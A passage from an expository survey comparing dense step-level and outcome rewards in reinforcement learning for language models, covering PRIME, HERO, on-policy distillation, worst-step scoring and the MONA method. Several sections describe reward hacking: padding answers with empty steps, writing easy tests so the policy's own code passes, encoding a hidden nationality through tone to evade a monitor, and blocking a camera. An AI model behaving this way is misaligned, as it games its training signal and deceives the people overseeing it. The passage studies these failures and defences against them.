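PRIME reached the outcome-only run's training reward in 40% as many rounds. Each PRIME round took 680 seconds, compared with 531 for the outcome-only run, so PRIME was about twice as fast overall. It kept its lead when Cui and colleagues trained for 800 rounds or sampled 16 answers per prompt, so the benefit of dense scores was not limited to short training or small groups of answers.

Cui and colleagues found that reward models became more accurate when they kept training on the policy's latest answers. A reward model trained in advance on 500,000 additional examples and then frozen became steadily worse at telling the policy's correct answers from its wrong ones.

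The token-level detail may matter less than these results suggest. In another comparison, Cui and colleagues used the reward model's scores only as a baseline, a prediction that the trainer subtracts from the final result. Write $v(y_{<t})$ for the sum of the token scores before token $t$ and $v(y)$ for the sum over the whole answer. Token $t$ then gets one of these advantages:

$$\text{as a baseline: } r_o(y)-v(y_{<t}) \qquad\qquad \text{as rewards: } r_o(y)+v(y)-v(y_{<t})$$

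Using the scores as rewards worked much better, and the two versions differ only by $v(y)$, a single score for the whole answer. Subtracting $v(y_{<t})$ leaves the average update unchanged, as with potential-based shaping, so on average the rewards version is equivalent to adding one graded score to each answer's final result. Scoring token by token changes only how noisy the updates are. PRIME's main runs also subtract an average from every token's score, so the equivalence is only approximate there.

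*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) raises a related objection. PRIME's reward model learns from complete answers, but the trainer uses it to score partial ones. A model can fit the totals well and still get the parts wrong, as Jia and colleagues' example of canceling errors showed.

### Keeping a reward model's scores in line with a checker

Another approach is to let a reward model grade answers but prevent it from overruling a program that checks them. HERO, the method in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, does this by sorting the answers to a prompt into those the checker accepts and those it rejects. Within each set, it rescales the reward model's scores to run from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Calling the rescaled score $u$, the reward is

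$$\hat r=\begin{cases}-\alpha+2\alpha u & \text{if the checker rejects the answer}\\ (1-\beta)+2\beta u & \text{if the checker accepts it}\end{cases}$$

With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 0.05, rejected answers score between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. A rejected answer can never outscore an accepted one, however high the reward model rates it. Scores now differ even when all eight answers to a prompt are rejected, so the policy still receives an update.

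The team at Meta tested checkers and reward models on 750 answers to math problems that are hard to check automatically. The best checker accepted no wrong answers but missed 32% of the correct ones, often because of how the model had written them. A reward model with a low threshold accepted 92% of the correct answers and 46% of the wrong ones. Simply adding the two signals together tended to make training unstable.

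In the next experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base trained on 2,000 problems with easily checked answers. On four tests of the same kind, HERO averaged 62.0%, compared with 58.3% for the checker alone and 56.4% for the reward model alone. On two tests with answers that are hard to check, which another AI model graded, HERO scored 66.3%, the checker alone 57.1% and the reward model alone 54.6%. Training with the checker alone worked worst when the training problems were hard to check. It left the model at 47.4% on the four easily checked tests, slightly below its starting score of 48.2%, while HERO raised it to 56.8%.

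Grading the rejected answers helped more than grading the accepted ones. This fits the explanation that HERO works partly by getting a signal from groups that would otherwise provide none. But the narrow reward range for rejected answers limits the reward model's influence only in groups that also contain accepted answers. If every answer fails, dividing by the standard deviation, as the original GRPO does, removes that limit, and the reward model's scores alone determine a full-sized update.

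HERO gives one score per answer, so it does not show which step went wrong. *VeriGate* (2026) applies the same principle to step scores. It uses a pass/fail checker to control how they are used in GRPO, because learned step scorers can be biased and easy to exploit.

### Four comparisons from 2026

More recent results are mixed. Step ratings improved the coding agents in *FLARE* (2026), and Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) reported a larger gain on school math in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*. In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, the benefit of partial credit depended on the model. Chen, Jian and colleagues (2026) found in *ACE-SQL* that a denser reward made a database assistant worse.

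| Comparison | Model | Task | Dense signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FLARE* | Coding agent | Fix faults in software repositories | Another model rates each step, and the average is added to pass/fail | Dense 41.2%, outcome 37.8% |
| Palandye and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B | School math problems | Share of steps that match a worked solution | Dense 63.7%, outcome 53.8% |
| *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-1M | Put paragraphs back in order | Share of paragraphs in the right place | Similar on Llama, dense much better on Qwen |
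| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Turn questions into database queries | Overlap with columns used in successful queries | Dense 62.1%, sparse 65.3% |

**Coding agents.** FLARE uses a 4-billion-parameter model to label each step of an attempt as safe, a trivial risk or a critical risk, and to name the type of error. To create the model's training labels, the researchers traced failed attempts backward from the failing tests to the steps that caused the failure. They also inserted errors into successful attempts, reran the agent from that point, and labeled an error critical if the agent seldom recovered.

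The trainer scores these labels using measured success rates. A safe step gets a higher score if attempts that continue from such steps succeed more often than average, and a risky step gets a larger penalty if its type of error usually leads to failure. Later steps count for more, and penalties grow when errors are repeated. The trainer averages the step scores and adds the average to the pass/fail result.

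The agent improved on all four software benchmarks, including from 57.4% to 60.2% on SWE-bench Verified and from 24.1% to 28.5% on SWE-Compass. The first gain is 14 more solved tasks out of 500, which could be chance on its own, but chance is less likely to be the full explanation when all four benchmarks improved. The step scores also predict success fairly well without the final result. Given one passing and one failing attempt, the passing one scores higher about 76% of the time.

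**School math.** Palandye and colleagues trained a model with only 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school word problems with worked solutions. The process reward is the share of the model's calculations that match the solution, with a penalty for writing far too many steps. The outcome reward checks only the final number. They also trained on three mixtures:

| Weight on the process reward | Accuracy |
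|---|---|
| 100% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 61.1% |
| 50% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 49.3% |
| 0% | 53.8% |

Accuracy generally rose with the weight on the process reward, but the 10% mixture did worse than the outcome reward alone. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two signals conflicted. They ran each condition only once, so random variation between training runs could also explain the result. If random variation can produce a 4.5-point gap between two nearly identical rewards, the 10-point advantage for process rewards is less certain.

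The process-trained model's higher accuracy also came with worse reasoning. On 45 questions, 22% of its solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the outcome-trained model and 56% for the untrained one. It wrote longer solutions that often contradicted themselves. The 90% mixture's accuracy was less than three points lower, and 60% of its solutions were well formed.

**Paragraph ordering.** Each document in this task is missing two to eight paragraphs. A random order of eight has a 1 in 40,320 chance of being entirely correct, but it puts one paragraph in the right place on average, so even a poor model's scores vary under partial credit. This explains why an exact-match reward could fail on the harder items. But the Llama and Qwen models are similar in size and trained on the same documents, so it does not explain why the Llama model learned about equally well from either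 reward. The team suspects that rare rewards made the Qwen model's training unstable.

**Database queries.** ACE-SQL trains one model to choose the relevant columns of a database and then write a query that uses only those columns. Chen and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense reward for choosing columns. For each question, they recorded the column sets that appeared in correct queries. The sparse reward required an exact match with the most common set. The dense reward gave credit for covering part of any recorded set, minus a penalty for columns that no correct query had used.

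Before reinforcement learning, the model answered 63.6% of 1,534 test questions correctly. The sparse reward raised this to 65.3%, and the dense one lowered it to 62.1%. With this many questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the 1.5-point drop is weak evidence that the dense reward hurt accuracy. The 3.2-point gap between the two rewards is stronger evidence that the sparse one was better.

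Partial credit was a poor guide here because a query usually needs all its columns. Choosing three of the four columns earns 0.75 even if the query cannot work without the fourth. Choosing every column from every recorded set earns the full reward, although it leaves the model with unnecessary columns to sort through. Chen and colleagues found that the updates for choosing columns were about twice as large as those for writing queries through much of training. They think the more frequent reward for choosing columns crowded out learning to write queries, since one model does both jobs.

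The choice of training questions also favored the sparse reward. Chen and colleagues trained only on questions for which 2 to 14 of 16 sampled queries were correct at the start. Most groups for query writing would then contain both successes and failures, which reduced the need for partial credit.

In all four comparisons, the trainer turns the dense signal into one number per output, so no step gets its own advantage. These experiments therefore test whether more detailed scores help to rank whole attempts. They provide little evidence about whether training the policy with feedback on individual steps helps.

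### A teacher's probability for every token

On-policy distillation does give each token its own score. A student model writes an answer, and a teacher model calculates how likely it would have been to write each of the same tokens. Training minimizes the average of

$$\sum_t\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big]$$

over answers $y$ that the student writes. This quantity is the reverse KL divergence, a measure of how far the student's behavior is from the teacher's. It is zero when the two give every token the same probability.

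Each token's advantage is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. A token with a probability of 50% under the student and 1% under the teacher has an advantage of $\ln(0.01/0.5)\approx-3.9$, while one with 10% under the student and 60% under the teacher has an advantage of about 1.8. The version in Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, from October 2025, scores each token without accounting for its effect on later ones.

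"On-policy" means the student learns from its own answers. In ordinary distillation, the student copies answers the teacher wrote, so it never practices recovering from mistakes the teacher does not make. Training with outcome rewards avoids that problem but gives only one reward per answer.

The company illustrates the method with a question about how many whole ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan. The student treats it as an arithmetic problem and gets it wrong. The teacher gives low probabilities to the tokens that begin the mistaken reasoning, but not to the wrong answer at the end, which follows from that reasoning. An outcome reward would have discouraged every token equally.

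In a larger test, Thinking Machines Lab started with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had been trained on 400,000 teacher-written answers and scored 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 updates of on-policy distillation raised its score to 70%. The company estimated that reaching 70% by training only on the teacher's answers would have required about two million of them and 9 to 30 times as much computation. The lower figure assumes the answers already exist, and the higher one includes the computation needed to generate them. Qwen's developers had reported a similar advantage over outcome rewards. On-policy distillation scored 74.4% with 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning scored 67.6% with 17,920.

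These comparisons leave out the computation used to create the teacher. The clearest example is a Thinking Machines Lab experiment in which the teacher and student were the same size. The lab first trained a base model with outcome rewards for 70 updates, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than ten updates and used 50 to 100 times less computation. But the teacher came from the first training run, so the two steps together used more computation than outcome rewards alone.

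The company thinks reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to search for a good strategy, and that teaching the strategy to another model takes little. A developer saves money if a teacher already exists or can teach several students. Training the student on 5,120 of its own answers to just one math problem brought it close to the teacher's AIME score, because the teacher's probabilities carry information about how to reason as well as what to answer.

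### A model as its own teacher

The teacher can also be an earlier version of the student. Thinking Machines Lab wanted an assistant that knew the company's internal documents, so it trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of documents and ordinary chat. The model's score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its instruction-following score fell from 85% to 79%. The company then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher on general chat prompts, which raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the document score to 41%.

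In another version, often called self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with extra help in its prompt, such as a worked example. Tokens that become more likely with the help get a positive score. In *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens*, the blogger nrehiew warns that some of the largest differences in likelihood may reflect style and not what helps solve the task. Each update then contains more information than a pass/fail result, but also more noise and bias.

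*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* identifies two conditions for successful distillation. The student and teacher must reason in compatible ways, and the teacher must offer abilities that the student's training has not already covered, not just score higher on tests. Both kinds of self-teaching can meet these conditions. An earlier version of a model may still have a skill that later training damaged, and a copy of the model that is given a worked example has information that the student lacks.

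### When to use outcome rewards and when to use a teacher

Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, asked how best to use a limited set of problems with checkable answers to produce a good small model. A developer can train the small model on the problems directly with outcome rewards, or train a larger model that way and then use it as the small model's teacher.

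The experiment used a 1.7-billion-parameter student and an 8-billion-parameter teacher, both from the Qwen3 family. The student first learned to match the teacher's probabilities on answers the teacher had written. It then switched to on-policy distillation, which trained it on its own answers.

| How the small model learned | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome rewards only | 75.9% | 19.8% |
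| Teacher without outcome-reward training | 71.5% | 15.0% |
| Teacher with outcome-reward training | 79.3% | 25.2% |
| Same trained teacher, no on-policy stage | 76.0% | 22.4% |
| Same trained teacher, on-policy stage only | 77.6% | 23.0% |

The teacher helped only after it had itself been trained with outcome rewards. Without that training, its token scores were just as dense but produced a worse student than outcome rewards did. A larger teacher did not solve the problem. With an untrained 14-billion-parameter teacher, the student scored 72.8% on MATH-500. An 8-billion-parameter Llama student scored 55.4% with an untrained 70-billion-parameter teacher, 59.8% with outcome rewards, and 62.1% with the trained teacher. Trained teachers also did better than outcome rewards in programming, by 3.3 and 3.8 points on two tests.

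Without first training on teacher-written answers, the student often writes things that the teacher would almost never write. A few tokens then get very large negative scores and dominate the update. After some of this training, the student's own answers are close enough to the teacher's for the scores to be useful.

Outcome rewards became useful to the student again once it had learned from the teacher. In a separate experiment, Sang and colleagues used half of the problems to train the teacher and to train the student with it, which brought the student to 75.4% on MATH-500. Training the student with outcome rewards on the other half raised its score to 78.5%. Extra training on problems from the first half raised it only to 75.7%, so most of the gain came from the new problems.

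The paper recommends using scarce checkable problems to train the model most able to discover good solutions, then using dense scores to transfer what it learned to a smaller model. The comparison holds the number of problems fixed but not the amount of computation, and training a larger model first takes a lot of it. The advice therefore suits developers who are short of checkable problems more than those who are short of computing power.

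### What separates wins from losses

How closely the dense score is tied to the final result explains several of these outcomes. PRIME keeps retraining its scorer on new results, and freezing the scorer made it less accurate. HERO prevents a rejected answer from outscoring an accepted one. Sang and colleagues' teacher became useful only after training on outcomes. In the database experiment, by contrast, the model could earn most of the dense reward with a column choice that made a correct query impossible.

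School math seems to be an exception, since the process reward worked best there with no separate outcome reward. But that process reward already included much of the outcome reward, because each of its scores came from comparison with a correct solution, and the last calculation in such a solution usually gives the final answer.

The gains probably also come from extra information in the dense rewards. The process reward for school math uses worked solutions that the outcome reward does not. HERO adds a 7-billion-parameter reward model to the training of a 4-billion-parameter policy, and FLARE's scorer learned from detailed diagnoses of failures. A developer can benefit whether the gains come from the frequency of the scores or the information in them, but an experiment can isolate the effect of density only if it builds both rewards from the same information.

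PRIME, the document task and ACE-SQL come closest to that. Dense rewards helped in PRIME, helped one of two models in the document task, and hurt in ACE-SQL. PRIME's scores come entirely from final results, so its gain fits Jia and colleagues' suggestion that any practical advantage of step rewards comes from the training algorithm. The other two results show that the advantage is not reliable.

Model size could matter, since small models succeed less often and so learn less from outcome rewards. Sang and colleagues' models with 1.7, 8 and 14 billion parameters reached 75.9%, 88.4% and 89.5% on MATH-500 with outcome rewards alone, but larger models are also more capable to begin with. HERO improved on the checker by 3.7 points with a 4-billion-parameter model but only 2.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model that started out much weaker, so a weaker model does not always benefit more.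 None of these teams varied size while holding everything else constant.

Theory predicts dense rewards help more on longer tasks, and the gains on coding agents are consistent with this. But FLARE also added a trained diagnostic model, and its trainer gave every token in an attempt the same advantage. A better test would give the same agent short and long versions of one task and check whether step scores help more on the long one.

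Most of these experiments used open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than leading assistants. Many of the reported scores average over several sampled answers per question. This reduces the noise in measuring a finished model but does not show how much repeating the training would change the result.

Teams also tend to test methods they designed, and may tune them more carefully than the alternatives. The best range for HERO's scores, for example, differed between kinds of problem. This bias can favor dense or sparse rewards. ACE-SQL's own method used the sparse reward, with the dense one as a variant for comparison. Palandye and colleagues had no new method to promote, but their finding rests on a single run of each reward with the smallest model.

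## How models exploit dense rewards

If a scorer overrates every step and the rewards are summed, the excess adds up. Overrating by 0.1 adds 0.1 to a single final score, but it adds 2 to a sum over twenty steps. The policy can increase the excess further by taking more steps.

Suppose a scorer rates each step of the invoice fix from 0 to 1. One attempt has five useful steps that score 0.9 each, for a total of 4.5. Another has twenty empty steps, such as reopening a file the assistant has already read, that score 0.8 each, for a total of 16. The scorer correctly rates every useful step above every empty one, but a policy trained on the sum learns to take empty steps. An extra point for a working fix would not change this. The problem comes from adding up the scores, as it did for the agent that rode its bicycle in circles. If the trainer instead scores each attempt by its worst step, the useful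 attempt gets 0.9 and the empty one gets 0.8.

### Padding with empty steps

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) report that a model learned to pad its answers this way. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on math problems with PPO, rewarding correct answers and adding a learned scorer's rating of each step. To train the scorer, they had another model try to finish each partial solution eight times, and they labeled the latest step correct if any of the eight tries succeeded. This method tends to label filler as correct, because an empty step seldom stops the other model from solving the problem.

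The policy's solutions grew longer and split into many short steps. When one question asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the policy wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored 0.98 and 0.93. Later steps were just a word or an emoji but still scored between 0.1 and 0.2, and the total reward for the attempt was 146.42. In Gao and colleagues' main settings, a correct answer added 5 to the reward and each step added up to 1, so six filler steps at 0.9 added more than a correct answer.

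They tried two remedies. Clipping subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each step's score $r_k$ and reduces any positive result to zero. Differencing subtracts the next step's score:

$$\text{clipped: } \min(r_k-\eta,\,0)\qquad\qquad \text{differenced: } r_k-r_{k+1}$$

With $\eta=0.85$, the five useful steps in the invoice example add up to 0 and the twenty empty ones to −1, so under clipping the policy gains nothing from extra steps. With differencing, the trainer drops the last step's score, and only the outcome reward applies to that step. All the other scores except the first cancel, so the two attempts earn 0.9 and 0.8 however long they are. The step rewards from any step onward add up to that step's own score, so high scores later on do not add to its credit. Unlike a potential-based bonus, differencing can still change which policy is best, because the first step's score depends on what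 the policy does.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
| Correct answers and raw step scores | 11.2% |
| Correct answers and clipped step scores | 30.3% |
| Correct answers and differenced step scores | 30.7% |
| Correct answers and step scores with both remedies | 31.4% |

The 11.2% was measured after the first of five passes through the training questions, because accuracy fell after that. The remedies clearly prevented the collapse, but the evidence that the repaired step scores add anything is weaker, since the 0.9-point gain over rewarding correct answers alone could be chance. However, Gao and colleagues trained six models with both remedies and saw gains on nearly every measure, which makes chance less likely.

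They also padded correct solutions by hand with repeated or meaningless steps. Many of the padded versions got higher raw scores than the originals. In some cases, padded versions also scored higher under two common defenses against long answers: a fixed penalty for each step and dividing the total score by the answer's length.

### Scoring an attempt by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, noticed a mismatch in how developers use step scorers. To choose among several finished answers, developers usually rank each one by its lowest step score, and this works well. In training, they add the scores up. Cheng and colleagues changed training to match. If $w$ is the worst of $n$ steps, the credit for step $t$ is

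$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w\end{cases}$$

Every step up to the worst one receives the worst step's score, because those steps led to it. Later steps receive nothing. In practice, the trainer uses a smooth approximation that weights each score $r$ in proportion to $e^{-r/T}$, with $T=0.1$, so that low scores dominate. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 then add up to about 0.20 instead of 2.9.

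The team trained its scorer on PRM800K, a public set of human judgments on individual steps of math solutions. The team then trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 competition problems. The table gives the average over five math tests for the 7-billion-parameter math model.

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 39.5% |
| Sum of step scores | about 30% after 80 updates |
| Worst step score | 49.3% |
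| Correct answers only | 48.3% |
| Worst step score, plus known answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

Training on the sum of the step scores collapsed after 25 updates. The scorer gave high scores to general remarks about how to approach a problem and low scores to incorrect calculations, so the model learned to make plans without carrying them out. When the reward depended on the worst step instead, the model needed only about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500 as when it was rewarded for correct answers alone.

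The best result in the table depends on a single exam. On AMC 2023, which has only 40 questions, the model trained with the mixed reward scored 82.5%, and the model rewarded only for correct answers scored 60%. On the other four tests, they averaged 46.0% and 45.3%. Cheng and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint from each run, which favors a method whose performance peaks and then collapses.

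Training with the worst-step rule eventually collapsed when the step scores were the only reward. After about 270 updates, the model began answering math problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The scorer rates each step without information about whether another will follow, and it doesn't mark a polite remark as a mistake. An attempt's lowest score can't rise as the model adds steps, so the rule removes the incentive to pad but also encourages the model to stop early.

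Known answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this in the main run but did not help in another run, where the team doubled the weight of the step scores. In that run, the model began to write long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker still accepted, and training collapsed within five updates.

### Later tests of the worst-step rule

An average would also rank the two invoice attempts correctly, at 0.9 and 0.8, so comparing the minimum only with the sum is a weak test. But empty steps can raise an average. If an attempt has one bad step at 0.1 and four good ones at 0.9, its average is 0.74, and adding twenty empty steps at 0.8 raises the average to 0.79 while the minimum stays at 0.1.

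Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, compared averaging the step scores with taking the lowest one, training on multiple-choice medical questions without the correct answers. When they used the average, the reward rose to its maximum while accuracy fell. With the lowest score, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average accuracy over four question sets rose from 63.5% to 74.0%. They also gave zero to any response without a readable answer, so a model can't earn reward by replying only "Thank you".

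The scorer may matter as much as the rule. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) reused Cheng and colleagues' code and worst-step rule with two new scorers, both trained on the solutions in PRM800K. One was trained on the human labels. The other used no labels and was trained on the probabilities a language model assigned to each step being correct when given several solutions together.

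With the scorer trained on human labels, the 7-billion-parameter math model collapsed in fewer than 50 updates. With the unlabeled scorer, it completed training with no sign of reward hacking and scored 82.9% on MATH-500, compared with 80.1% when only correct answers were rewarded. On a general 7-billion-parameter model, both scorers eventually failed. Gadetsky and colleagues could not fully explain the difference. They note that the unlabeled scorer may be worse than the best supervised ones at finding mistakes, so accuracy at marking errors does not fully predict how well a scorer will hold up in training.

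*Hindsight Memory-PRM* (2026) describes a partial counterexample from training a model to manage its memory. Summing step scores gave worse results than a rule based on the minimum, even after the researchers equalized the average size of the two rewards. But they did not see the score rise while performance fell, so summing can hurt without visible reward hacking.

### Is density the cause?

If frequent scores were harmful in themselves, scoring every token should do more damage than scoring every step. In the 2026 Stanford student report *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, Gernitis tested three reward densities with the same algorithm. The model, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, scored 37.5% on a set of math problems before training. Gernitis did 18 training runs with each reward, each lasting 100 updates.

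| Reward | Scores per attempt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | One | Rose to about 52% |
| Learned step scorer, summed | One per line of text | Peaked at about 48%, then fell to 0% |
| Teacher model's probabilities | One per token | Rose to about 43% |

Training with the densest reward was stable, but training with step scores collapsed in every configuration. The policy trained on step scores wrote more and more lines until it had no room left for an answer. Before that happened, the trainer's practice of adding up the scores of all later lines had made the advantages about nine times their normal size, which had much the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by nine.

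The comparison shows that a signal on every token need not cause a collapse, though it does not isolate the effect of density, because the trainer summed the step scores and left the teacher's scores separate. The formula for on-policy distillation suggests why a signal on every token can avoid a collapse: a token's average score is never above zero, so extra tokens cannot raise the expected total. Clipped step scores have the same property. The teacher's signal was still a worse guide to correct answers than the answers themselves, and the student's responses also grew to the length limit.

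Finer scores can also be noisier. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025), a study of agents that take many turns, reports that learned rewards for each token worked less well than learned rewards for each step.

Its results also support tying credit for a step to the success of the whole task, so that an agent cannot earn reward for steps that look promising but don't lead to success.

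The timing of process rewards matters too. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a judge rewarded video-editing agents for habits such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on their work. When the weight on these rewards was fixed, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agents kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a final edit. When the weight was instead reduced to zero between updates 20 and 30, the agents kept the useful habits and scored 0.568 on three types of task, about the same as the 0.559 from outcome rewards alone.

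Developers often respond to such failures by patching the score. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to write critiques that resembled human ones. The first score measured how many of the human points the model covered, and the model produced far too many critiques. After noticing this, the team switched to a score that also penalized irrelevant points, but the model then repeated identical critiques. The team had to notice that too before it could tell the scorer to check for repetition.

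### The safety case for judging steps

So far, models have exploited the dense score, and the final answer has served as a check on it. Some safety researchers expect the reverse for more capable systems, because a final result can look good for bad reasons. Stuhlmüller and Byun made this argument in 2022 in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, written for Ought, which was then building the research assistant Elicit.

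Any measurable outcome is only a proxy. A company can measure profit or user ratings, but it cannot fully specify "no side effects we would dislike if we understood them". Training on the measure rewards a policy for whatever raises it. If tampering with a sensor or misleading an inspector is easier than doing the work, a capable enough system will eventually find that shortcut, and training will reinforce it. The problem gets worse as systems become more capable, because their shortcuts become harder for people to see.

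People also trust many things before seeing the outcome. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan well. Stuhlmüller and Byun want AI systems to earn trust the same way, by dividing a task into steps that people can understand and judge on their merits. This would also allow training on tasks whose outcomes arrive too late to use, such as forecasts of a policy's effects over several decades.

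The padded math solutions do not refute this argument, because no person endorsed those steps and the trainer rewarded the policy for later scores as well as immediate ones. They do show that scoring every step can still leave the policy with an incentive to plan ahead to exploit the scorer.

### How MONA removes the incentive

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a training method that targets this incentive. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action that maximizes the reward now plus the expected reward from later steps:

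$$r(s_t,a_t)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>t}\gamma^{\,j-t}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

MONA drops the sum over later steps and replaces it with an overseer's forecast:

$$r^{I}(s_t,a_t)+r^{A}(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the action's results. The policy can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look worthwhile to the overseer in advance.

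Suppose the assistant first writes tests for the invoice page and then writes code that has to pass them. The overseer checks only whether the tests are correct, so easy tests and thorough tests both score 1. Code written for the easy tests passes them all and scores 1, while code written for the thorough tests scores 0.6. Ordinary training uses the total score, which is 2 with easy tests and 1.6 with thorough ones, so it favors easy tests. MONA instead trains the test-writing step on that step's score alone, which is 1 either way. This gives the assistant no reason to prefer easy tests, even though the overseer never noticed the loophole.

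Farquhar and colleagues call a reward hack multi-step if it requires at least two steps that work together. MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into one step, such as code that looks up the expected answer to each test. A developer therefore has to keep each step small enough for an overseer to judge.

### Three test environments

The first environment closely resembles the invoice example. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for short programming problems and then wrote code, and an AI judge scored the tests for correctness but not for coverage. Over ten runs of each method, the model given ordinary training wrote simple tests, and its code scored well on them but poorly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on the held-back tests. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model to act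 as a bad programmer, which makes the setup less realistic.

In the second environment, the same model summarized a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct label, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model avoided the penalty but still conveyed nationality through its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favorably and an otherwise identical English applicant's as a concern. When the researchers changed only the nationality, this model's accuracy fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not. The MONA model reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality. More generally, penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning can make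 that reasoning less informative about how the model reaches its decisions.

The third environment is a small grid where an agent should push one block into a hole. A camera ends the attempt when it sees a block go in, so an agent that obstructs the camera's view can push in two blocks and collect the reward twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated from the original team's released data that ordinary training led to this hacking in 91.5% of attempts and the intended behavior in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

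Both methods received the same step rewards in these comparisons, so the difference came from whether training passed later rewards back to earlier steps. The evidence is still limited to toy settings, and the two language tasks have only two steps each.

### Where the approval comes from

MONA's protection disappears if the approval depends on observed outcomes. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues scored each summary by letting a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and checking the result. The policy again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the frozen copy responded to that tone.

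MONA is useful only if the overseer's judgment differs from the outcome reward where the outcome reward is wrong. The rollout-based scores in VinePPO and in Setlur and colleagues' progress rewards don't meet this condition, because they inherit any flaws in the outcome reward.

A real overseer will also make mistakes. In the grid, noisier forecasts forced the agent to optimize over more steps to do the task well, which made it more likely to block the camera. Heath replaced the perfect forecasts with simple learned classifiers. The best run showed no hacking but only 11.9% intended behavior. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to hack. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether learned approval would stay safe with full training.

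### What approval costs

Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that training a whole system on its final results will almost always do better on any single measure. Farquhar and colleagues accept a similar loss of performance with their method, MONA. Their example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which experts thought was a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved the move in advance, so MONA would have been unlikely to teach it. They do not recommend MONA for current systems, because they think developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking in them.

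*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023) makes a stronger objection. It accepts that the method would stop training from reinforcing small manipulations nobody notices, but doubts that a system trained this way could accomplish much. For example, an AI designing an airplane might propose asking a bolt supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. This might be exactly the right question, but to reward it properly, an auditor would have to recognize it as the useful one among thousands of similar proposals, without the knowledge the AI has built up during the project. To acquire that knowledge, the auditor would have to redo much of the work.

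The same problem affects requests for information. If the AI asks to buy a $225 safety standard, saying it is unsure of a rule, the auditor cannot tell whether it is. Training rewards the requests that seem useful to the auditor, which may differ from the ones the AI needs. The essay also suggests that a system could develop long-term aims of its own despite step-by-step approval, but warns that these views assume a particular design for future AI and may not apply to language models.

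Farquhar and colleagues' partial answer is that people can often recognize a good plan they could not have devised. An overseer can also consult a research team or a prediction market before approving a step. But better forecasters bring back some of the risk. Traders in a market on the loan task might notice the hidden nationality, predict a high score, and so lead the overseer to reward the trick without understanding it.

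Approving steps also takes expert time that could be spent specifying outcomes. In all three environments, the researchers already had an outcome measure that exposed the hack: better tests, applications with the nationality changed, and a count of the blocks in the hole. A developer with those measures could put them in the reward and reuse them on every attempt, whereas an overseer has to judge new steps each time. For the invoice bug, an hour of writing tests for the annual report would probably do more good than an hour of approving file searches.

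That approach works only if someone can anticipate the hack or recognize it afterward. The researchers could write their measures because they had designed the loopholes. MONA is meant for cases where nobody knows what the loophole looks like. The outcomes of Stuhlmüller and Byun's forecasts over decades would come too late to measure for training.

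## Studies of how finely people should judge

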